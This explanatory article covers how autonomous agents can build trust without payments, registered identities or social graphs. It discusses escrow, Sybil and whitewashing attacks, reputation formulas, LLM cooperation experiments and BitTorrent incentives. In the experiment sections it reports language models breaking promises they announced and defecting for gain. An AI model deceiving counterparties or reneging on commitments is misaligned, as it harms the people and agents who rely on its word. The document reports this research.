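# How autonomous agents can trust each other without payment systems, registered identities or known relationships

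## What payments, registered identities and known relationships do for trust

Autonomous agents are programs that choose their own actions towards a goal, including which other agents to deal with. Some work in open systems, which are networks that any agent can join without an operator's approval, and often have to rely on agents they have never met. People and firms in that position rely on three things: payments that one side can withhold or forfeit, identities that are hard to replace, and acquaintances who can vouch for a newcomer. Software agents may have only some of these, or none. The possible substitutes for a missing one depend on how it supported trust.

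Suppose one agent, the client, needs to clean a dataset full of duplicates and misspelled names, and a second agent, the cleaner, offers to do the work. Neither knows anything about the other, so whoever moves first takes a risk. If the client pays first, the cleaner can keep the money and send nothing, and if the cleaner works first, the client can take the file and refuse to pay. Some harms are harder to notice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, warns that a worker can return subtly corrupted data or steal private data that came with the task. Each agent is the other's counterparty, meaning the agent on the other side of a deal, whose conduct affects how it turns out.

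### Trust and reputation

Trust is one agent's willingness to rely on another despite the risk of loss. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calls this decision trust and distinguishes it from reliability trust, the estimated probability that the other party will perform. Someone who refuses to climb down a worn rope in a fire drill may well use it in a real fire because staying put is more dangerous, even though they think the rope is just as likely to break.

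A simple calculation connects the two kinds of trust. Let the client gain G if the cleaner does the job properly and lose L if it does not, and let p be the client's estimate of the probability that it will. The client gains on average by relying on the cleaner when p is greater than L / (G + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, p must exceed 0.8. If the client can recover 30 of that loss through a refund, p must exceed only 0.5. A support such as a refund can therefore make a deal possible without making the cleaner more reliable. Jøsang notes that an agent may find some dangers intolerable however unlikely they are, so this calculation does not settle every case.

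Reputation is what others can learn about an agent's past conduct. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats it as a public history, and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for each task. A client might trust a cleaner with a list of restaurants but not with a set of medical records. Private knowledge can also outweigh the public record, so a client that has had ten good jobs from a cleaner may keep using it despite complaints from others.

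### Payments

With a payment system, neither agent has to hand over something valuable and trust the other to reciprocate. Under escrow, a third party or a program holds the client's money until the work passes a check. The agent doing the work can see that the money exists, and the client cannot secretly withdraw it. If the work fails the check, the client gets a refund.

The design in *Intelligent AI Delegation* goes further. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves funds when agreed conditions are met, holds the payment in escrow. Before starting, the cleaner deposits a stake, which it forfeits on proven misconduct. The contract treats the work as good unless the client challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond, which discourages baseless complaints. If the software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it, and the contract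 then returns or takes the stake. The cleaner receives compensation if the client cancels.

Payments also leave proof that a transaction took place. After accepting the file, the client signs a credential certifying that the cleaner completed the task to the given specification on that date. The transfer stays on the blockchain, and a future client can check both records.

Escrow still needs someone to decide whether the file is clean. If a test can decide this, as it can for much computer code, payment can be automatic. Data is often harder to check. A leftover duplicate is easy to find, but two people wrongly merged into one record may go unnoticed for months. If an error surfaces after the dispute period in this design, the cleaner loses reputation but no money, so even a complete payment system relies partly on the cleaner having an identity whose reputation it wants to protect.

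Without payments, the client in the example can offer only a favour in return, such as some computing work next week, and nothing enforces that promise. There is no escrow, refund, stake, compensation or receipt. Both agents can still refuse to deal with each other again, but neither can recover anything from this deal, a loss that experimenters have measured.

### Registered identities

A registered identity ties an agent to a name that it cannot easily abandon, so its past conduct stays on its record. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving each agent a decentralised identifier, a unique name that the agent or its owner controls with cryptographic keys and can carry from one platform to another. The agent signs its messages with those keys, so impostors cannot use its name to gain trust.

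Registration also makes exclusion possible. Regulators could revoke a rule-breaker's credentials, and *Virtual Agent Economies* raises the option of outlawing deals with unregistered agents. A ban does little unless the excluded agent has trouble coming back, and a cryptographic name alone doesn't prevent its return. The paper recommends one type of identifier for disposable agents because an agent can derive it from a new key without registering anywhere, which makes the name easy to replace even though it is hard to forge. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) separates an agent's protocol identity, the identifier that a system records, from its economic identity. The economics of replaceable names depends on the difference between the two.

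The third function is to lead to someone who can be held responsible. A program has no assets unless somebody gives it some, and no court can imprison it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an accountability vacuum where agents make high-value transactions with no human observer and no verifiable identity. Responsibility can also become untraceable if the cleaner passes half of the file to a third agent, which then calls an outside tool. According to *TessIndex* (2026), current identity infrastructure cannot trace authority from humans through agents to the tools they invoke. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose that the client hold the cleaner liable for the whole job and that the cleaner recover the cost from its subcontractor. This works only if every agent and tool in the chain can be traced to somebody who can pay.

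Without registered identities, the client in the example can still use escrow and may get its money back for this file. But the cleaner that botched the job can escape its bad record by returning under a new name, a tactic called whitewashing that Feldman and Chuang study in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*. The client also has nobody to pursue for damage larger than the stake, such as the leak of everyone's address.

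### Social graphs

A social graph is a record of who already knows or vouches for whom, formed outside the dealings in question. Its most familiar use is for introductions, as when the client asks a long-standing partner to recommend a good cleaner. Jøsang distinguishes two kinds of trust in this situation. The client needs referral trust in its partner, which is confidence in the partner's recommendations, and the partner needs functional trust in the cleaner, which is confidence in the cleaning itself. The client can rely on the referral only when both kinds of trust concern the same purpose. If the partner has only found the cleaner excellent at translation, it has no basis for recommending it for data work. Referrals should also rest on first-hand experience, because otherwise agents can repeat one agent's experience through the network until it looks like independent support.

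Bad news also spreads through the same links. If a cleaner cheats one member of a close group, the others will probably hear about it, and the cleaner may lose their business too.

The third function is to make it hard for one party to pose as many. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities to fake support or gain influence. The cleaner, for example, might present twenty satisfied customers that are all copies of itself. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) defends against this by using the friendships in a social network. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and connect them to one another, but each link to an honest person requires that person's consent, so the fake accounts have few links to the rest of the network.

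SybilGuard uses this shape to limit fake identities. Each participant traces a random route of fixed length through the graph and accepts a stranger only if their two routes cross. Honest participants pair each incoming link with a fixed outgoing link, so routes that arrive by the same link follow the same path from there on. Routes from the fake region can reach honest participants only through the few links between them, and those that enter by the same link therefore merge. If the attackers have g such links and each route is w steps long, an honest participant accepts, with high probability, no more than g × w fakes. In an experiment with a million participants, w was about 2,000. Each honest participant the attacker fools could thus let in up to about 2,000 fake identities, which is a loose bound.

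The method also depends on the quality of the links. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) examined about 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, then China's largest online social network. More than 70% had no link to any other fake account. The attackers had instead sent friend requests to popular users, and the accounts blended into the graph. In a smaller checked sample, people accepted 26% of requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% from ordinary ones, which still gave an attacker about one new link for every four requests.

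Yu and colleagues specified links between people who trust each other, such as colleagues or relatives, so Renren's casual friendships do not refute their reasoning. But the defence also needs enough links for random walks to spread quickly, and stricter graphs can have too few. Yang and colleagues cite research which found that random walks spread too slowly through networks of strong real-world trust for this family of defences to work well.

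With no social graph, the client in the example gets no introductions or warnings. It may receive twenty glowing references without being able to tell how many agents wrote them.

### Four separate needs

The client needs to predict how the cleaner will behave, deter bad behavior, get compensation for any loss, and tell whether it is dealing with one party or many. A mechanism can meet one of these needs without meeting the others. A stake deters cheating and covers part of the loss, but it doesn't help the client judge whether an honest cleaner is competent. A long record helps the client predict the cleaner's behavior but provides no compensation.

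Prediction and deterrence are easy to confuse because a good record usually supports both. When an agent stands to gain more from one fraud than its reputation is worth, its record still suggests that it will be honest, but the risk of losing that reputation no longer deters it from using it to cheat. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by making honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer grew suspicious and the sale fell through, but nothing in the ratings had indicated a fraud.

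Prediction is also limited by the newcomer problem, the difficulty of judging an agent, or of being judged, without a history. A human shopkeeper can signal trustworthiness by renting smart premises. Such signals are missing in online markets that cannot tie accounts to real-world identities, as *Evidence-Based Trust* (2010) observes, so each party has to build its reputation inside the market. A client that accepts every newcomer invites whitewashing, where agents escape a bad record by returning under a new identity, but refusing all newcomers shuts out honest ones. One compromise in *Intelligent AI Delegation* is to start agents that have earned little trust on small transactions under close oversight. For example, the client could send a hundred rows first and the rest later.

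It is very hard to tell one party from many when no outside authority certifies identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave the attack of posing as many parties its name, considers tests in which a participant sets each stranger a task that uses up a limited resource, such as a computing puzzle with a deadline, on the assumption that one machine cannot do the work of two. But an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests do not all happen at once, the attacker can take them one after another and acquire as many identities as it likes.

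Letting accepted participants vouch for others does not prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. If a system admits anyone whom five members vouch for, five colluding members can admit any number of false identities, and so can a single member with enough computing power to obtain five identities. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible in a large system with no central authority, except under conditions that no real system could meet. Some systems that appear to have no central authority rely on an outside one. For instance, a network that identifies its members by internet address depends on the organizations that assign those addresses.

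Payments can help here only by making identities expensive. Yu and colleagues mention a fee for each identity but add that it may drive away honest users. Another option, described in *Virtual Agent Economies*, is proof of personhood, a credential showing that a unique human stands behind an agent. An issuer might base it on an iris scan or on the person's links to other verified people. The credential therefore depends on the human's registered identity or known relationships, so it doesn't help agents that can draw on neither.

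### Turning a history into an estimate

Where a history does exist, the simplest useful way to turn it into a prediction is the beta reputation formula of Jøsang and Ismail. If an agent has produced r good outcomes and s bad ones, the estimated probability that the next will be good is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The formula assumes that, before any dealings, the client treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Good outcomes then make higher rates more plausible, and bad outcomes make lower rates more plausible. The result is a curve called a beta distribution. The formula gives the average of this distribution, which is 1/2 when there is no history.

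An agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75, and an agent with a single good outcome scores 2/3, or 0.67. The first agent's curve gives about a 3% chance that its true success rate is below one half, while the second's gives a 25% chance. A client that compares only the averages will miss this difference, which is the most important consideration for a large or irreversible job. In the earlier arithmetic, the client needed a probability above 0.8 without a refund and above 0.5 with one, so either agent would get the job only with a refund.

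The formula assumes that an agent's success rate stays the same, but this is false for an agent planning one large fraud. Jøsang and Ismail offer two adjustments. A forgetting factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of each outcome as newer ones arrive. At 0.9, an outcome ten jobs old counts about a third as much as a new one. The system can also give more weight to expensive transactions, so that an agent does not earn a high score from a string of trivial jobs.

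Neither adjustment helps when agents can change names at will. A cleaner with one good outcome and five bad ones scores 0.25, but can return to 0.5 by taking a new name. Any agent with more failures than successes can raise its score this way, which is called whitewashing. If the client also counts reports from strangers, the cleaner can raise its new score from 0.5 to 0.92 by inventing ten satisfied customers. It can also use them to lower an honest rival's score by reporting false failures.

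## An experiment comparing binding payments with repeated dealing and reputation

Agents that cannot pay each other may still cooperate if they expect to meet again, or if future partners will know how they behaved. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these incentives with binding payments. They had large language models, the text-generating programs that run most current AI agents, play games in which everyone does well if all cooperate but each player can gain by exploiting the others. They measured how much of the benefit of cooperation the models achieved under different rules.

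### The games and the rules

The simplest of the four games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's points, and the second is the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1 point each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating. The client and the cleaner face the same problem when nothing enforces their deal.

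In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally, so each player gets back only half of any point it contributes. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gets a bonus of 2 and the other pays a penalty of 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

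The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with extended reasoning and one without. The instructions gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1 and told each model to maximise its own points.

With no special rules, the models played once. Under repetition, they kept playing the same partner. Under reputation, they played a new random partner each round and saw a record of that partner's past play. Under mediation, they could hand their choice to a program that followed a published rule. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. Only contracts included a payment system. Repetition and reputation relied on persistent names, which the experimenters guaranteed. No version included a social graph.

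### When repeated dealing is enough

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can use direct reciprocity, helping those who have helped them, as in the file-sharing system BitTorrent. The threat of losing a partner's cooperation deters defection only if the two are likely to meet again.

Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects in every later round. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the current one. A player that always cooperates can expect

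2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

points in total. A player that defects now gets 3 points, but only 1 point in each later round, which adds up to

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The comparison is the same in every round, so a player with no reason to defect now will have no reason to defect later.

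Models of games that never end use a discount factor in place of δ. This number, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round counts today.

The players also must not know which round is the last. If they know, nothing deters them from defecting in that round, so both defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and by the same reasoning they defect in every earlier round too.

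In the experiment, δ was 0.8, which makes cooperating worth 10 points and defecting worth 7. The models saw only the last three rounds, so a defection could eventually drop out of a partner's view. But even with only three rounds of punishment, a defector would lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 expected points, after gaining 1 by defecting.

### What the other rules can achieve in theory

Reputation allows indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. Strangers must then punish defections, but they may struggle to tell whether an agent that defected last round was exploiting an honest partner or punishing a cheat.

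Tewolde and colleagues tested two kinds of record. The first-order record showed a partner's own recent rounds. The deeper record also showed the earlier rounds of the agents that partner had faced, which can reveal whether a defection was a punishment. If the deeper record is complete, agents can follow a rule called standing, under which they cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Every agent starts out good and becomes bad only by defecting against a good one, so an agent can punish a cheat without becoming bad itself.

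A mediator can support cooperation in a single round. Suppose it cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, but defects on behalf of a player that delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates then does better by delegating too, because it gets 2 points instead of the 1 at most it would get by acting for itself.

A contract directly changes how many points each player gets. If both players agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2 points, each gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. In the experiment, the models proposed mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

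The central theorem of *CoopEval* is that all of these rules allow cooperation in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mediation and contracts allow an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates whenever this is better for every player than the outcome they would otherwise settle on. Repetition and reputation also allow one if another round is likely enough. With complete histories, repetition and the deeper record meet a stricter standard, which requires that players would still benefit from carrying out their threats if someone defected. The proof does not establish this for the first-order record or for records that cover only a few rounds.

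However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every rule. The theorem shows that selfish agents can cooperate, but leaves open whether they will.

### How much the models cooperated

With no special rules, all the models except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues put the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The table gives their results for each game, converted to this scale. The last column gives the average after a simulated selection for better-performing models.

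| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, first-order record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, deeper record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
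| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The selection process represents users gradually switching to whichever models earn the most. It starts with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increases the shares of those that score above average. With no special rules, this removed the more cooperative models and made everyone worse off. With repeated dealing, it raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.99, almost as high as with contracts.

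There is no such figure for reputation because the simulation requires a fixed payoff for each model against each possible set of opponents. Under reputation, a model's payoff also depends on what the players did earlier with other partners.

### Why reputation did so badly

Part of the problem was the first round, when no agent had a history. In that round, models other than the two Gemini models defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Many agents therefore began with a bad record, and agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round.

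Cooperating did little to improve how an agent was treated. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. Agents have little reason to build a good record if it earns them no more trust than having no record. But all the agents started together, so they met partners without a history only in the first round. Some of the difference may reflect a general decline in cooperation after that.

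The models' written reasoning suggests that uncertainty was another cause. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the explanations. Under reputation, 58% mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, the highest rate under any of the rules. Some explanations under repetition mentioned reciprocity, but none under reputation did.

The deeper record did not help either. Average welfare was lower than with the first-order record, although the error ranges overlap. Language models may handle long histories badly. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play repeated games with the same partners for up to 500 rounds, and found that longer visible histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. One model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92% with two past rounds visible to 21% with 80.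 Replacing the real history with invented cooperative rounds of equal text length restored much of the cooperation, so the damage came largely from the history's content rather than its length. *CoopEval* used much shorter histories, so this may explain only part of its result.

In the prisoner's dilemma with first-order records, the average score was 1.54 points when the chance of another round was 0.7, but 1.32 when it was 0.9. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because a good reputation should be more valuable when more rounds are expected. Either the models were not reasoning about their reputations this way, or the difference is partly noise.

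### How much of the gap is due to payments

Contracts scored 0.80 and repetition 0.59, but nearly all of the difference came from two of the four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts added only 0.07, and in the trust game they did worse than repetition. These results do not support treating the overall gap as the value of a payment system.

Mediation is a better comparison because it also involved proposals, votes and a binding commitment, but no payments. It reached 0.70, which suggests that much of the benefit of contracts came from making commitments binding. The remaining difference disappeared after selection and arose largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator. Agents without a payment system could therefore recover much of what they lose with a mediator they all trusted, but that is a demanding requirement among strangers.

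Payments also let some models profit at the expense of others, which the averages don't show. The version of Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while GPT-4o scored 0.45.

The figures are uncertain. Each combination of models played each game only three times under each set of rules, and Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that individual results may not be statistically significant. The error range is ±0.14 for repetition and ±0.04 for contracts. These ranges reflect differences between the four games, so other games could give quite different averages. Newer models have also replaced all six tested. The selection results suggest that the gap between repetition and contracts could shrink as agents improve, at least in games this simple.

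The experiment also gave reputation better conditions than an open network would. Every record was accurate, and no agent could change its name or invent a satisfied customer. Reputation still did badly, so the gap between it and contracts could be wider where records contain lies. The conditions favored contracts too, because the software always identified who had defected and collected the payment automatically. Defection can be harder to detect in practice, since a client may not know that its dataset was badly cleaned.

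Another assumption is that agents care about the future. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that repeated dealing may do less to sustain cooperation if agents don't care about the reputation of their future continuations. People can copy or retrain an agent, so it may not have a single future self whose interests it protects. *CoopEval* avoided this question by telling each model to maximise its total points. In their own experiments, Perrault and Wilder found that framing a task differently could dramatically change the models' behaviour.

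### Later tests of contracts

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested similar rules in a more complicated setting. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, produced and bartered goods for 200 rounds. An agent could accept another's goods and deliver nothing in return. From round 51, the researchers added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 participants.

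Mediation again did well, giving honest agents a total of 1,556 points, compared with 1,209 with no added rules. Contracts gave them only 1,130 and a public reputation score 1,105, both less than with no added rules. Proposing, reviewing and signing a contract took several steps, and agents completed 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 without them. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, even though they had to pay a penalty for doing so.

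Even in the version without added rules, each agent traded with a fixed set of seven to nine neighbours, remembered its dealings with them and could warn everyone about cheats. That version therefore already had repeated dealing and informal reputation, which left less for contracts or a public score to add. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the smaller differences between versions may be due to chance.

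*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports better results for contracts. In its test, agents had to move around a board, bargain and manage limited resources. They cooperated better with contracts they negotiated themselves than with ordinary trading. Contracts that could be turned into programs worked best, though they may do less well in volatile conditions, where the parties cannot foresee every outcome. Together, the two studies suggest that contracts help when they are easy to make and cover the events that matter.

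Unenforced promises are much weaker. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models announce what they would do and then act as they liked. GPT-5.2 broke its word 97% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15% of the time in a game where the group's reward depended on its least diligent member. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in the second game but did so 62% of the time in another. An agent's honesty in one kind of deal is therefore poor evidence of its honesty in a different kind.

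### Making indirect reciprocity work better

The agents in *CoopEval* had to play whichever partner they drew, so they could punish a bad record only by defecting. Agents in an open system can often refuse to deal with such a partner. Ng and Shen cite an earlier system, RepuNet, in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut their links to defectors. RepuNet started with some altruistic agents, which may have helped. In Ng and Shen's own market, letting agents choose their neighbours scored 1,352 points, second only to mediation.

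Another experiment provides evidence that models use reputations when they can choose partners. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had five copies of GPT-5.1 play 50 games of Avalon, in which some players secretly try to sabotage the group's missions. In the last 30 games, the two players with the best reputations joined 46% more teams than the two with the worst. But the game assigned roles at random each time, so a player's past loyalty did not guarantee its loyalty in the current game.

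Agents also need to agree on what counts as bad behaviour. Under the simplest norm, image scoring, they approve of all cooperation and disapprove of all defection. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) explains that this norm doesn't distinguish punishment from exploitation, so an agent that punishes a cheat damages its own reputation. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged others by nearly the same norm when the researchers gave them only basic information. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that newer and larger models tend to move towards a more forgiving norm, under which agents also approve of defecting against someone with a bad reputation.

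Gossip can provide the missing context. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, using a game where one agent decides whether to give up c points so that another gains b points, with b greater than c. The two agents then switch roles and move to new partners, so nobody can repay a favour directly. A donor that gives loses c now but gains b in the next round if others reward its reputation. Giving is therefore worthwhile when the discount factor is at least c / b.

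Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave anything. Zhu and colleagues then added gossip by letting each recipient send everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Average cooperation rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed on what the numbers meant. Even with that agreement, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages.

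These results are much better than those for reputation in *CoopEval*, but the conditions were easier. The game was simpler, the discount factor was 0.99, and each group ran on a single model. Still, the agents with and without gossip played the same game, so gossip caused the improvement in that setting.

The gossip also remained useful when some agents lied. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping the pair. But the experiment tested only two attackers, who kept the same names throughout.

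## BitTorrent: exchange between strangers on direct experience alone

BitTorrent is a system for distributing files in which everyone who downloads a file also uploads parts of it to others. Its programs, known as peers, trade with strangers on a very large scale. In 2009, The Pirate Bay, the best-known public BitTorrent site, had around 21 million users active at any given moment, according to *Public and private BitTorrent communities* by Meulpolder, D'Acunto and colleagues. The basic system has no payments, registered identities or introductions. Peers choose their own identifiers and find each other through random lists of addresses. A peer knows a counterparty only through direct history, meaning what it has itself received from that counterparty, and it relies mainly on the last few seconds of that history.

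Peers depend on two outside services. One is a web server, where the file's publisher puts a small description of the file. The other is a server called a tracker, which tells each peer which others want the same file. The peers sharing one file are called a swarm.

### How a peer chooses its partners

*Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) explains the method. The publisher cuts the file into pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte, and lists a hash of each piece in the file's description. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and altering the data almost certainly changes the hash. A peer checks each piece against its hash before announcing that it has the piece. It usually asks for the rarest pieces first, so that it has something to offer others. A newcomer picks its first piece at random, because a rare piece may be available from only one slow peer.

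A peer uploads to four others at a time by default and "chokes" the rest, temporarily refusing to send them data. Every ten seconds, it ranks the peers that want its pieces by how fast they have sent it data over roughly the last 20 seconds. It then uploads to the three fastest.

The remaining slot goes to a peer regardless of what it has sent. This is called optimistic unchoking, and it lets a peer test strangers who might be better partners. The slot moves to another peer every 30 seconds, which is long enough for the one on trial to respond. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) makes new connections three times as likely to start in the trial slot as anywhere else in the rotation, to help newcomers get a piece they can trade.

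An earlier version ranked partners by their long-term totals. Cohen abandoned it because the value of a connection changes too quickly for old totals to be a good guide. Pkg.go.dev's *choker* (2026), a software library, still uses the short memory, with ten-second rounds and one trial slot.

### An example with five peers

Suppose peer A has three upload slots of 30 KB per second each, two for its best partners and one for trials. B sends A 30 KB per second, C sends 10, and D sends nothing to anyone. E joins after 25 seconds with no pieces. The table shows how fast A received data from each peer over the previous 20 seconds and how A then assigns its slots.

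| Time (seconds) | From B | From C | From D | From E | Best partners | On trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | – | B, C | D |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | B, C | E |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | B, C | E |
| 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 8 | B, C | E |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 16 | B, E | D |
| 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 16 | B, E | C |

D returns nothing during its trial, so A gives the slot to E. B happens to put E on trial at the same time. By 40 seconds, E has received one piece from A and a different one from B. A lacks the piece from B, so E starts sending it to A at 16 KB per second. E's average is still below C's after ten seconds, but it is higher after twenty, and E takes C's place 35 seconds after joining with no pieces.

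C now gets nothing from A and gives its own slot to another peer, but A tries C again at 90 seconds. D has received 1.8 MB over two trials without uploading anything.

### Why a few seconds of history are enough

A can manage with such a short memory, and can test strangers it knows nothing about, because it never risks much. A trial uses 900 KB of upload, or about 0.2% of a 400 MB file, and A keeps its own copy of everything it sends. If A loses 1 unit on a failed trial and gains 20 from a good partner, then by the L / (G + L) rule from the first section, a trial is worthwhile when the stranger has a chance of reciprocating above 1/21, or about 5%.

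A also finds out almost immediately whether it is getting anything back. It can check each piece against its hash as soon as the piece is complete, so a partner's honesty and skill hardly matter. Both sides want pieces at the same time, so neither has to accept a promise of data later. A 400 MB file has about 1,600 pieces, enough for two peers to exchange data many times within a few minutes.

Splitting an exchange into small steps also changes the incentive to cheat. Suppose two agents trade in n equal rounds. Over the whole exchange, each spends c to supply its side and receives goods worth v. An agent that withholds its share in one round saves c/n. If its partner then stops dealing with it, the agent loses a net gain of (v − c)/n in each of the m rounds that remained. Withholding pays only if

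c > m(v − c).

In a single-round exchange, no rounds remain afterwards (m = 0), so a party always gains by withholding. With many rounds, and goods worth three times the resources needed to supply them, a party gains by withholding only in the last round. If the goods are worth just 10% more than those resources, it gains by withholding in any of the last ten. The other party loses at most its contribution for one round, c/n.

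This calculation assumes that the later rounds would have gone ahead if nobody had cheated. As the previous section explained, cooperation can fail in every round if the peers know which one is the last. BitTorrent peers seldom know which round with a partner will be the last, because either may leave or find a better partner at any moment. The calculation also assumes that a cheat cannot get the remaining goods from another peer, but in a large swarm it often can.

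### Paying as little as possible

Cohen described the ranking rule as a variant of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying what the other side did last. Levin, LaCurts and colleagues argue in *BitTorrent is an Auction* that the rule works more like an auction. Peers bid for slots with their upload speed, and every winner receives data at the same speed. In the example, B and E each receive 30 KB per second from A, although B sends nearly twice as much as E. Each needs only to upload faster than C to keep its slot, so B could cut its upload to 11 KB per second and lose nothing.

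*Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007) introduced BitTyrant, a modified client that exploits this weakness. Its model of real swarms suggested that a peer sending each partner 100 KB per second could cut that rate to 15 and lower its chance of getting data in return by only about 1%. A further cut to 10 would lower the chance by roughly 40%.

BitTyrant searches for that threshold separately for each partner. It estimates u, the upload speed needed to earn a slot, and d, the download speed that the slot provides. Every ten seconds, it ranks peers by d/u and uploads to them in that order until it runs out of capacity. It lowers u by 10% for a partner that has reciprocated for three rounds and raises u by 20% for one that fails to reciprocate.

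Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant alongside a standard client in 114 public swarms, with the same upload limit for both. BitTyrant's median download was 1.72 times as fast, and a quarter of its downloads were at least twice as fast.

The effect on everyone else depended on what BitTyrant users did with the capacity they saved. In a test swarm of 350 machines, all using BitTyrant and still uploading as much as they could, downloads became faster overall because fast peers found good partners sooner. When the researchers capped fast peers' upload speed at the point where uploading faster gained them little, the average download time for a slow peer rose from 314 to 733 seconds. Even for peers that could upload at 100 KB per second, it rose from 108 to 190 seconds.

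BitTorrent therefore depended on fast peers giving more than the rules required. Piatek and colleagues concluded that it worked well because most people ran the standard software without trying to cheat. Relying on such behavior is riskier with autonomous agents that can adjust their own strategies, or whose owners switch to whichever program performs best.

Levin and colleagues proposed a different rule, PropShare. A peer reserves 20% of its upload capacity for trying new partners and divides the rest in proportion to what each partner recently sent. In the example, A has 90 KB per second, so it would divide 72 among B, E and C. They send 30, 16 and 10, and would receive about 39, 21 and 13. A partner that sent less would receive less, and one that split itself into several identities would gain nothing, because their shares would add up to the same amount. PropShare was faster than the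 standard client in 20 of 21 public swarms.

### Downloading without uploading

The trial slot creates another weakness because it gives data to peers that have sent none. *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* presents a client that could download entire files without contributing any real data. *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit* describes an existing client modified so that it never uploaded. The modified client requested more addresses from the tracker every 15 seconds and connected to every peer it found. With so many connections, it nearly always had a trial slot from at least one peer. It also found more of the peers that already had the whole file, which upload without requiring anything in return.

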